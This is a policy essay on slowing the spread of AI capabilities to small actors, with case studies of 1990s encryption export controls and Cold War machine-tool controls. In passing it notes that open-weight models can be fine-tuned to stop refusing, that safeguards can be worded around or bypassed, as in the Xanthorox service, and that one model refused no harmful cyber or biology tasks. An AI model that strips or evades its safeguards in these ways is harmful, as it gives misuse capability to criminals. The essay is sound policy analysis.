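# Can the spread of general-purpose AI capabilities to small actors be slowed?

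## What it means to slow the spread of a capability

The spread, or diffusion, of a technology is the growth over time in the number and kinds of actors able to use it. Governments have often tried to slow the spread of dual-use technologies, which have both ordinary and harmful uses. During and after the Cold War these included machine tools, supercomputers and encryption software, and later drones, designs for 3D-printed guns and AI chips. Governments have usually relied on export controls, which require a government licence to send a good, file or service abroad or to a foreign person. In 2025 and 2026 governments and companies turned to AI models themselves, specifically general-purpose models, which can write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. A model that finds security flaws in a program can help both intruders and the people who maintain the program.

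### Models, weights and safeguards

A model of this kind consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers, each the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. A computer finds these numbers in training, by running examples through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the first and most computationally demanding stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in operations, that training or running a model takes. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it did. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without paying for the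 training.

A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and users send requests to it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Either can have safeguards, which are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that detect and block misuse. The developer of a closed model can also monitor traffic, fix a weakness for all users at once and close accounts. A motivated user of an open-weight model can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing, or delete the filtering code. Hosting sites can take down a dangerous model, which Bengio and colleagues note is a real barrier for many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

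### Small actors

Small actors are individuals, criminal groups, militant groups and small organisations without the resources of a state or a large company. They differ a good deal in skill. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyist hackers at the bottom to the best state services at the top. Professional hackers are in the second-lowest class, and cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees are in the third. Most small actors with bad intentions fall into the lowest three classes. A skilled syndicate can break into a company, but neither it nor a hobbyist can train a leading model, so both can only use models that somebody else has trained.

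A control that works against a rival state may not work against small actors. A state that wants to train the best models needs clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and an exporting government has a chance of noticing an order that large. A criminal who wants to run a downloaded model may need only a handful. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes that export controls on chips are useless against somebody stacking eight graphics chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build a world-class cluster.

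Toner attributes the difference to what a policy is trying to restrict. If the target is the frontier, meaning the best models at any given moment, officials can track the largest and most expensive computing projects. A fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice break into a power grid, is harder to restrict because it gets cheaper to reach every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. Better chips and algorithms lower the price of training a model to a given performance, so more actors can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the richest developers reach new capabilities first, so they can stay ahead while the capabilities they reached two or three years ago spread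 to other actors.

Hardware requirements look like a real but temporary obstacle for small actors, which makes them one more source of delay. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls and cyber security, argues that organised crime and enthusiasts are unlikely to be the main actors, given the infrastructure and skill needed to run frontier AI. The largest open-weight models do need more hardware than most people own, but users can rent it from a cloud provider. Toner also says that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often be done on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. *Sovereign by necessity?* itself mentions early evidence that lone operators and unskilled teams already use AI from somewhat behind the frontier to scale up conventional attacks.

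### Four levers

A control has to act on something. For AI the candidates, or levers, are hardware, files, know-how and access to a hosted service.

Hardware is the most convenient of these for a government. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) explains that policy had come to concentrate on hardware because capable models needed huge data centres that few firms could pay for, and because chips come from a very concentrated supply chain and are physical objects that an authority can detect, count and withhold. Kembery worried about models that escape these controls because they are small enough to train below a regulatory threshold, or because their makers hide or publish them. Once a model's weights are public, the expensive work of training is already done, and hardware controls can restrict only the much smaller number of chips needed to run it.

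The most important file to control is the one that holds the model's weights. As long as a developer keeps that file secure and unpublished, nobody else can run the model independently. A single leak or release ends this control, because copying the file costs almost nothing.

Know-how covers the techniques for building and improving models. Some of it is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a technique is harder to guard than a weight file because it sits in code, documents and people's heads and can leak through casual conversation. But a stolen weight file works at once, while a technique is worth little to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Leaked know-how therefore matters to most small actors indirectly, by helping a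 large company catch up that may then publish weights. The paper makes an exception for cheap methods of getting more out of an existing public model, such as fine-tuning (a short further round of training) or better prompting, which a small team or even one person can use.

Closed developers routinely control access to their models by selling their use as a service without handing over the model files. They can check who their customers are and cut them off. They can also offer a model only to selected users, such as security teams, which is known as restricted release. But customers can resell their accounts or find wording that gets past the safeguards. A competitor can also train its own model on the hosted model's outputs to gain some of the same abilities, a practice called distillation.

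The measures against proliferation in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) match these levers almost one for one. They include securing model weights and algorithmic secrets, giving access only to a limited set of users, and restricting open release. One measure involves both files and hardware. Developers could build models that run only on particular chips, which would make a leaked file hard to use without those chips.

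### When a delay counts

Slowing the spread of a capability means delaying the date when small actors get it. Preventing the spread is a different aim, and a single failure defeats it, because it requires that no small actor ever gets the capability. Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) points out that nuclear control rests on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, and that it has still taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck in AI and suspect that non-proliferation can delay the spread by a few months at most. Someone who wants only to slow the spread can accept most of that argument, because they already expect the capability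 to reach small actors eventually.

The most obvious measure of how well a control slows the spread of a capability is delay, meaning how many months later an actor gets the capability than it would have without the control. The date without the control is always an estimate. A second measure is the extra money, labour or risk of arrest involved in getting the capability. A smuggled chip works as well as a legal one, but a buyer who pays double gets half as many for the same money. A third measure is the number of actors that the control keeps out. Removing a model from the main hosting sites may delay an expert by only an afternoon but stop thousands of casual users altogether.

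The fourth measure is which actors the control delays, and it can reverse the conclusion drawn from the other three. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding a model delays only those who lack another route to a comparable capability. A criminal group that can buy access through an intermediary loses little time, while a rural hospital's two-person security team, also a small actor, waits the full term because it obeys the rules.

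A slowdown is meaningful only if it lasts long enough for people to reduce harm and they use the time to do so. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first frontier model with a dangerous capability and the point when everyone has access to that capability. In that time, power grid operators could rework their security, software firms could use the newest models to check their own products, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment and expand the screening of DNA orders. The time needed depends on the task. Six months may be plenty to fix a known flaw in a widely used program but far too little to build the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Toner concedes that some buffers may turn out too short for the work required.

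Slowing the spread of a capability delays its useful applications as well as its harmful ones. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* and add that controlling who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows.

### The number of suppliers

Simple arithmetic shows how fast the difficulty grows. Suppose that a closed model reaches some dangerous capability, and that five other developers, working independently, will each eventually publish the weights of an equivalent model, taking 30 months on average. Suppose also that the hazard is constant, meaning that a developer who has not yet published always has about a 1 in 30 chance of doing so in the coming month, no matter how much time has passed.

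The probability that one such developer has published nothing after t months is e^(−t/30). The probability that all five have published nothing is that number to the fifth power, e^(−5t/30), or e^(−t/6). The first release therefore comes after 6 months on average, even though each developer averages 30. The five release rates add, a rule that Commey applies to a single actor with several routes to the same capability.

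If one of the five is persuaded never to publish, four remain, and the average wait rises from 6 months to 30/4, or 7.5 months, which is about six weeks longer.

| Suppliers still free to release | Average wait for the first release | Chance of a release within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 months | 86% |
| 4 | 7.5 months | 80% |
| 3 | 10 months | 70% |
| 2 | 15 months | 55% |
| 1 | 30 months | 33% |

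Restraining four suppliers moves the average from 6 months to 30, and 15 of those 24 extra months come from restraining the fourth.

A state with its own laboratories can in principle develop a capability itself. A small actor relies on what others build, so it can get the capability as soon as anyone makes it available, however cautious other developers are. The criminal market already depends on other developers' models in this way. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence analysts reported that Xanthorox, an underground service marketed as an independent model, actually relied on open-source software and on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed.

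Kyle Chan's Brookings Institution essay *AI risks from non-state actors* uses the term "safety arbitrage" for seeking out the least restrictive AI system available in either the United States or China. Models differ widely in what they refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Someone whom Claude refuses loses little capability by switching to GLM-5.2, since the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (July 2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it only 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks.

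Real suppliers work at different speeds, so restraining some of them causes more delay than restraining others. If one developer takes 10 months on average and the other four take 60 months each, the first release still comes after 6 months on average, because 1/10 + 4/60 = 1/6. Restraining one of the slow developers raises that average to 6.7 months, while restraining the fast one raises it to 15.

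The assumption of a constant hazard is also doubtful, at least early on, because an imitator needs time to train a model. If each of the five suppliers' release dates were equally likely to fall anywhere between month 20 and month 40, the average for each supplier would still be 30 months, but the first release would come after about 23 months, and restraining one supplier would delay it by about three weeks. The buffer would be longer than under a constant hazard, but almost none of it would be due to the restraint.

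Developers also do not work independently. They read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and distil one another's models. If a developer that the others learn from holds back, that can slow them all, and in that case the delay is longer than the table shows.

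## Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies, diplomats and spies. In the 1990s companies and private individuals began to want it for email, online shopping and the files on their own computers, and the United States government tried to slow its spread with export controls. The controls covered software, which costs almost nothing to copy and which programmers in dozens of countries could write themselves. They failed for some users but not for others, although people usually describe them as a complete failure.

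### Software on the munitions list

The State Department's Munitions List covers tanks, missiles, submarines and other military goods that nobody may export without the department's licence. The department added cryptography, the making and breaking of ciphers, in the 1970s or 1980s. Cindy Cohn, a lawyer who later fought the controls in court, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that this mattered little to civilians at first because few of them needed strong encryption.

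In the 1990s, the list covered encryption devices and programs, as well as "technical data", meaning information about cryptography that was not yet part of a product. Officials also applied it to programs that contained no encryption but let users add it. Inside the United States, anyone could sell and use encryption of any strength.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains why software firms wanted to avoid needing a State Department licence. The department could take as long as it liked and could refuse on general grounds of national interest, even if foreign firms already sold an equivalent product. The Commerce Department, which licensed dual-use goods from its own list, had to decide within 120 days and consider whether equivalent products were available abroad. A firm's best option was to have its product moved to the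 Commerce list.

After talking to senior officials, the Council's committee concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread and use of strong cryptography around the world, and to let the government see and influence what vendors were building, since vendors needed permission to export. Senior intelligence officials accepted that eavesdropping would get harder in the long run whatever they did. They wanted to slow the spread of encryption, so a fair test of the controls has to start from that aim.

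Officials also made exceptions where weak encryption would clearly do harm. Banks could buy products of any strength for money transactions, and the foreign branches of American firms usually got a licence. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected changes to a file went to the Commerce list automatically.

### Forty bits

For ordinary software, the limit was on key length. In 1992, after an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, the government began to move mass-market programs to the Commerce list if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. If a cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to use brute force, trying the keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many, or about 3 × 10^26 times. The committee could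 find no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and suspected it was a political compromise.

The limit soon looked very low. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, decrypted an order form sent to Netscape's online shop under 40-bit RC4 encryption. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in 8 days after searching just over half of the possible values. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in 8 days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. A year later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on about 250 workstations.

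The undergraduate's machine tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed the time for a complete search grows like this:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years |

The middle row is less reassuring than it looks, because a brute-force search can be split among many machines with almost no loss of efficiency. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's civilian cipher, had a 56-bit key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in under three days with a special-purpose machine that had cost less than $250,000. Improvements of this kind don't come close to making a 128-bit key searchable.

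The rules also limited public keys in exportable products to 512 bits. Two computers that have never been in contact use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key for their session. Public keys have to be much longer than these secret keys to give the same protection, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value. Researchers publicly broke a 512-bit key in 1999.

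### PGP, a printed book and the courts

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, in June 1991. Phreak FM (2026) recounts that Zimmermann wrote it between consulting jobs, without funding, and gave it to a few friends, who posted it on electronic bulletin boards. Within weeks people were running it in Europe, Asia and South America. From its second version, in 1992, PGP used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, so anyone abroad with a modem could now have encryption that no government could break by brute force.

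In 1993 federal investigators began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. Zimmermann faced three years of legal risk, and the case may well have frightened other programmers, but investigators could not recall the copies of his software already in circulation.

Meanwhile it was becoming hard to defend where the export controls drew the line. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook full of cipher programs could be exported freely, but a disk containing the same programs could not. In 1995 MIT Press published the whole source code of PGP as a book. Readers abroad could scan the pages, correct the scanning errors and turn the text back into a working program, as volunteers in Europe did with a later version in 1997. The publishers relied on the First Amendment's protection of printed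 books, and the makers of 3D-printed gun files later relied on the same amendment to protect their designs. The government never challenged this argument in court against PGP.

The government had to defend the rules against Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley who had written a cipher and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department said he needed a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, in *Bernstein v. United States*. He argued that source code is a language in which mathematicians and programmers express ideas to one another, so requiring official permission before they publish it is censorship. A district judge agreed in 1996, and a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in May 1999.

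The appeals court then cancelled the panel's opinion by deciding to rehear the case before a larger bench, and the government loosened the rules before any rehearing took place. Popular accounts often leave this out. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent that case back to a lower court without striking down the controls. The lawsuits added to the pressure on the government but never produced a lasting appeals court ruling against the controls.

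### The retreat of 1996 to 2000

In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, firms could then export products with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan for building products with "recovery" features, which would let a third party retrieve the key. They could export encryption of any strength in products that already had these features. In exchange for lifting the limit on key length, the government hoped to gain a way to read messages when it had legal authority.

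Few people outside the government liked the offer. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* discusses a related idea, key escrow, in which a government-certified third party would hold a key to every device. It finds that the evidence against key escrow was overwhelming by 1997. The policy also hurt American sellers in a way officials had probably not intended. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that foreign governments and security firms were telling customers that every American product had a back door for the US government.

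The administration announced a much simpler policy in September 1999 and put it into force on 14 January 2000. An American firm could now put strong encryption into a program for the general public and sell it abroad. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), vendors still had to submit products for review before selling them and report exports afterwards, and the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern".

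### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls had spent years collecting evidence that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. By March 1996, Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had listed 1,181 products worldwide, including American ones. The best-known count, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), came from George Washington University and updated the company's survey. It found 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of these 805 products used strong ciphers such as Triple DES or IDEA. It also counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products.

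Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this work. A more serious limitation is that a count of products is weak evidence of how many people used them or how good they were. Hoffman and colleagues found most of the new entries through web searches and judged foreign quality to be comparable to American quality on average. The National Research Council had looked at the brochures and manuals behind the earlier survey and found some poor designs. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and a manual from another country gave "billbum" as an example of what a user named Bill might choose. American products were not of a high standard either. An amateur reviewer with common programming tools got into the protected files of four out of eight popular American programs in less than two hours.

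Even so, the surveys show that the United States could not keep strong encryption from anyone who looked for it, because there were hundreds of suppliers in dozens of countries.

Foreign firms mostly lacked encryption inside the programs that people already used. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer in 1996. But foreign companies did begin to fill the profitable gaps that the controls left. The German firm Brokat entered internet banking by selling stronger encryption than German banks could get in the Netscape or Microsoft browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market, and encryption itself made up at most a tenth of its revenue.

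### Determined users and ordinary users

How long the controls delayed someone depended mainly on how much effort that person would make to get encryption. Major powers designed their own ciphers, so the controls did not delay them. The National Research Council estimated that hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download an encryption program from the internet. A dissident, a drug trafficker or a militant group with one competent member could have had PGP within weeks of its release.

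Most ordinary users used whatever encryption came with their software. Netscape offered its browser in two versions, a free download with 40-bit encryption and a boxed version for the American market that supported 128-bit encryption. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft received permission to ship Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace with a stronger one, though the committee expected that many would not. American information technology vendors made about half of their sales abroad. A second version was fairly cheap to write but much more expensive to market and support, so many firms built a single product weak enough to export.

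Netscape released its first browser with encryption at the end of 1994, but American firms could not freely export strong encryption to the general public until January 2000. This suggests that export controls delayed ordinary users' access to strong encryption outside North America by up to about five years. The delay may have been shorter, since vendors might not have made strong encryption the default immediately even without the controls.

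Officials could plausibly argue that this delay was what they had wanted. An intelligence service that collects foreign communications in bulk cares much more about the share of traffic it can read than about whether a strong encryption program exists somewhere on the internet. If one target in twenty installs PGP and the rest use whatever is on the computer, a control that fails to stop the first group still leaves nineteen out of twenty targets readable, and the twentieth can write securely only to others who have installed PGP. Supporters of the controls pointed out in 1996 that a significant fraction of intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. Some opponents also thought the controls were effective. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called them the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption.

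The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of cryptography worldwide, but it doubted that they were the main reason so few people used it. Few Americans encrypted anything either, although it was legal for them to do so, and many people did not think about security. The comparison with Americans is imperfect because the export rules had also weakened the default products in the United States. Better evidence comes from the years after 2000, when most web traffic stayed unencrypted for well over a decade even though the government now let vendors export strong encryption. This suggests that indifference, cost and inconvenience had prevented much of the use that the controls were meant to prevent.

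The delay mostly harmed people other than those the government wanted to watch. A National Research Council committee heard of a multinational company whose office in China was broken into, apparently by people who copied its computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed all of its cryptographic code for fear of breaking the rules, although products that only checked identities were exempt. Small organisations were also more exposed than large ones. The committee expected big corporations and rich governments to build their own encryption when they needed it, while small companies and poor governments depended on what they could buy. It recommended that the government promote the widespread use of cryptography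 and gradually relax the controls without abolishing them.

### Weak keys in 2015

One problem caused by the policy appeared only long after the policy had ended. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers first agree on which ciphers and key lengths to use. Because exported browsers could handle only weak keys, the protocol's designers included "export-grade" options. The legal reason for these options disappeared in 2000, but many developers left them in their programs.

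In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could make many browsers and websites fall back on a 512-bit export-grade key, even though both sides supported much stronger encryption. By then anyone could break such a key within hours using about $100 of rented computing. The NSA's website was among those vulnerable. Two months later researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar flaw in another method of agreeing on keys. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

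Software companies fixed both flaws quickly. Nobody knows how much harm the flaws did before then, because successful eavesdroppers leave few traces. Developers are partly to blame for keeping obsolete code for fifteen years. But that code existed only because the government had required weak products, and it exposed people the policy had never targeted, many of them American.

### The comparison with AI models

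Discussion of the encryption controls resumed in June 2026, after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, argued that the attempt to keep strong cryptography inside the United States had failed because nobody can put export controls on mathematics. It predicted that controls on AI would be short-lived too. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argued that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026) went further, arguing that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints.

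R Street's claim is too strong for the 1990s. The controls slowed the use of encryption to some degree through a commercial chokepoint. A few American companies supplied most of the world's browsers and operating systems, and they obeyed the law. Similar chokepoints may exist for open-weight models, for instance among the sites and cloud companies that most people use to get and run them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

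The comparison fits open-weight models best because, as with PGP, anyone can copy a weight file and nobody can recall it. Foreign suppliers are also ready to offer substitutes. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic and advertised it as a model without borders. William Reinsch was in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department when it loosened the encryption rules. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he lists encryption among the technologies where strict American controls led buyers to look for alternatives and other countries to develop them, even if the alternatives were worse at first.

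The comparison with encryption fits much less well on development cost. One programmer wrote PGP without funding, using published mathematics. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Graylin and Rosenwasser put spending on AI infrastructure by the largest cloud companies at about $725 billion for 2026. The number of developers also differs. Hoffman and colleagues counted 512 foreign companies in the encryption business, so restraining one more cipher company in 1999 would have changed nothing. Far fewer developers can train a model near the frontier, so restraining one of them can change the date of the first public release.

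A closed model also never has to leave its developer's servers. The ISACA post itself observes that the dispute over encryption was about whether a technology could cross a border, while a government can now have access to a hosted model withdrawn entirely. A 128-bit cipher from the 1990s still can't be broken by brute force, so once a determined user had one, there was nothing better to withhold. AI capabilities are still improving, so a small actor with last year's open-weight model lacks whatever only the newest closed models can do.

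The law is also unsettled. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that American export rules have long covered software, source code and electronic transmissions as well as physical goods. Bernstein argued that programmers read and write source code to communicate ideas. Nobody reads the billions of numbers in model weights that way, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

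Delaying ordinary users may also bring less benefit with AI than it did with encryption. In the 1990s, everyone who did not encrypt left more traffic for the intelligence services to read, so a control helped those services even if determined users could evade it. A similar control on AI models would stop many people who would never have done any harm. Its value would depend on how much of the danger comes from people with bad intentions who use only what is easy to get, and how much comes from the few determined enough to evade the control.

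## Precision machine tools, from the Cold War to the war in Ukraine

A machine tool cuts or presses metal into shape. The most precise ones are expensive, can weigh many tonnes and come from a limited number of firms, mostly in Japan, Germany, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan. Nobody can copy them over a telephone line, as people copied PGP. If export controls can hold back any dual-use technology, they should be able to hold back this one. Western governments have been trying to restrict its spread since 1950.

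### Cutting along several axes

In a computer numerical control (CNC) machine, a control unit turns a program into electrical signals for the motors that move the cutter and the workpiece. Each independent direction of movement is called an axis. With three straight axes, a cutter can reach any point on the top of a block, but only from one angle. Two more axes, which tilt or turn the tool or the part, let it follow a twisted surface such as a propeller blade. On a three-axis machine, a worker has to unclamp the part, turn it and line it up again to cut from another angle, and errors build up each time.

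Arms makers use CNC machines to make components of everything from mortar shells to cruise missiles, according to *War Machine* (2024), a study of Russian procurement by the American non-profit C4ADS. The machines also replace scarce skill. According to *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024), by the Russian investigative outlet IStories, Soviet arms plants relied on expert lathe operators and millers who took 10 to 15 years to train, and most of them retired or left after the Soviet collapse. A CNC operator needs about a year of training, so a factory that buys the machine no longer needs much of the tacit knowledge it has lost.

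### CoCom

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to restrict exports of strategic technology to the Soviet Union and other communist states. It began work in Paris in January 1950 and by the mid-1980s had fifteen members: Japan and nearly all of the NATO countries. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) calls it a gentlemen's agreement because no treaty bound the members to follow its decisions.

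The committee kept separate lists for atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods. The dual-use list included items that the Soviet bloc lacked and was unlikely to be able to make. Machine tools with three or more independent axes were among the forbidden goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, but for the more sensitive goods every other member had to agree. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, notes that the United States used this veto most often. Adding a product to a list also required unanimity, so western Europe and Japan, which generally wanted shorter lists than Washington did, could block additions.

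CoCom could not punish anyone. It had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and each government licensed and policed its own firms. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because the Soviet Union could get such presses from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. French firms had exported the presses to the Soviet Union without consulting the committee. France never admitted this, so CoCom turned down the American request, and Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the sale.

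### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

CoCom's best-known failure began with secrets that John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had been selling to the KGB. Soviet officials learned from them that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Early in 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation, approached the Moscow office of Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company. Wako Koeki then approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba.

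In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four propeller-milling machines for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes, cut along nine axes at once and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. A trading subsidiary of Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided the cutters, along with software for designing propellers. The contracts also covered five years of service.

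Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a different model with only two axes, for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for less advanced machinery. No Japanese official questioned the licence or noticed that the machines shipped were not the ones it covered. Engineers from both countries travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines, and two were in place at a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983. Toshiba Machine then sold four smaller five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million. They were running by late 1984.

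The embargo does not seem to have raised the price. Toshiba Machine's catalogue listed a machine of this type at $4 million to $5 million, and the Soviet buyers paid about $4.35 million each. The embargo can't have added much time either, since the first machines were installed less than four years after the first approach, and some of that time was spent building and assembling them.

Accounts of the discovery differ. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine in December 1985, and that he wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the case together from several clues. The public learned of the case from a Detroit newspaper in April 1987.

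The penalties were heavy by CoCom's standards. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, as did four executives of its subsidiary, Toshiba Machine, and police arrested two employees. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more in sales. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In 1988 the US Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years, and excluded both firms and the Toshiba parent company from federal contracts for the same period.

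Japan also strengthened its export licensing. A Tokyo court had ruled in 1969 that MITI could restrict exports only for economic reasons, which weakened the legal basis for the CoCom controls. According to Nomos Corporation, an American consultancy, a new law allowed controls for international security, and MITI increased its export-control staff from 40 to 103 within about a year. Nearly 2,200 companies set up internal checks. These reforms probably made a similar fraud much harder in Japan, but they came more than three years after the first machines were installed.

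### Quieter submarines

One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on submarine detection to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO had once heard Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only 10. Japanese officials disputed the American assessment. Marks cites an estimate of $8 billion, and King's College London gives a range from $1 billion to $100 billion. Such a wide range suggests that nobody had a good way of measuring the damage.

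The timing weakens the strongest version of the claim. Soviet submarines of the Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, were already much quieter than earlier ones. Wrubel lists three newer types, known in the West as Mike, Sierra and Akula, as 100 times quieter than older boats. But Soviet yards launched the first Mike and Sierra in 1983, before Toshiba's machines were in use, and engineers must have settled the design of their hulls and machinery years earlier. A submarine's pumps, turbines and gears also make noise, which designers reduce without a propeller mill by mounting the machinery on cushioned platforms.

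The machines may well have helped the Soviet navy produce good propellers faster and in greater numbers, but they can't explain an improvement that began before they were sold. A shipyard can change a propeller after launch, and a smoother, more accurate blade lets a submarine go faster before bubbles form along the blade and collapse noisily. American officials came to believe that the five-axis machines made the submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones made propellers for aircraft carriers.

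### The Soviet lag

CoCom's overall effect is even harder to measure than the effect of one sale. The Soviet Union clearly stayed behind the West in machine tools. C4ADS cites a 1983 CIA assessment that Soviet CNC machines were so poor that the government relied on "large-scale imports" from the West for defence production. Soviet progress during the 1970s and 1980s probably also depended on illegal purchases.

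Soviet copies of American computers give a rough measure of the Soviet lag in computing, which was about seven years in two cases. IBM delivered its first System/360 computers in 1965, and the Soviet bloc's copies, the Ryad series, appeared in about 1972. Apple began selling the Apple II in 1977, and Soviet factories began mass-producing a near copy, the Agat, in about 1984. By the time each copy appeared, American firms had newer machines.

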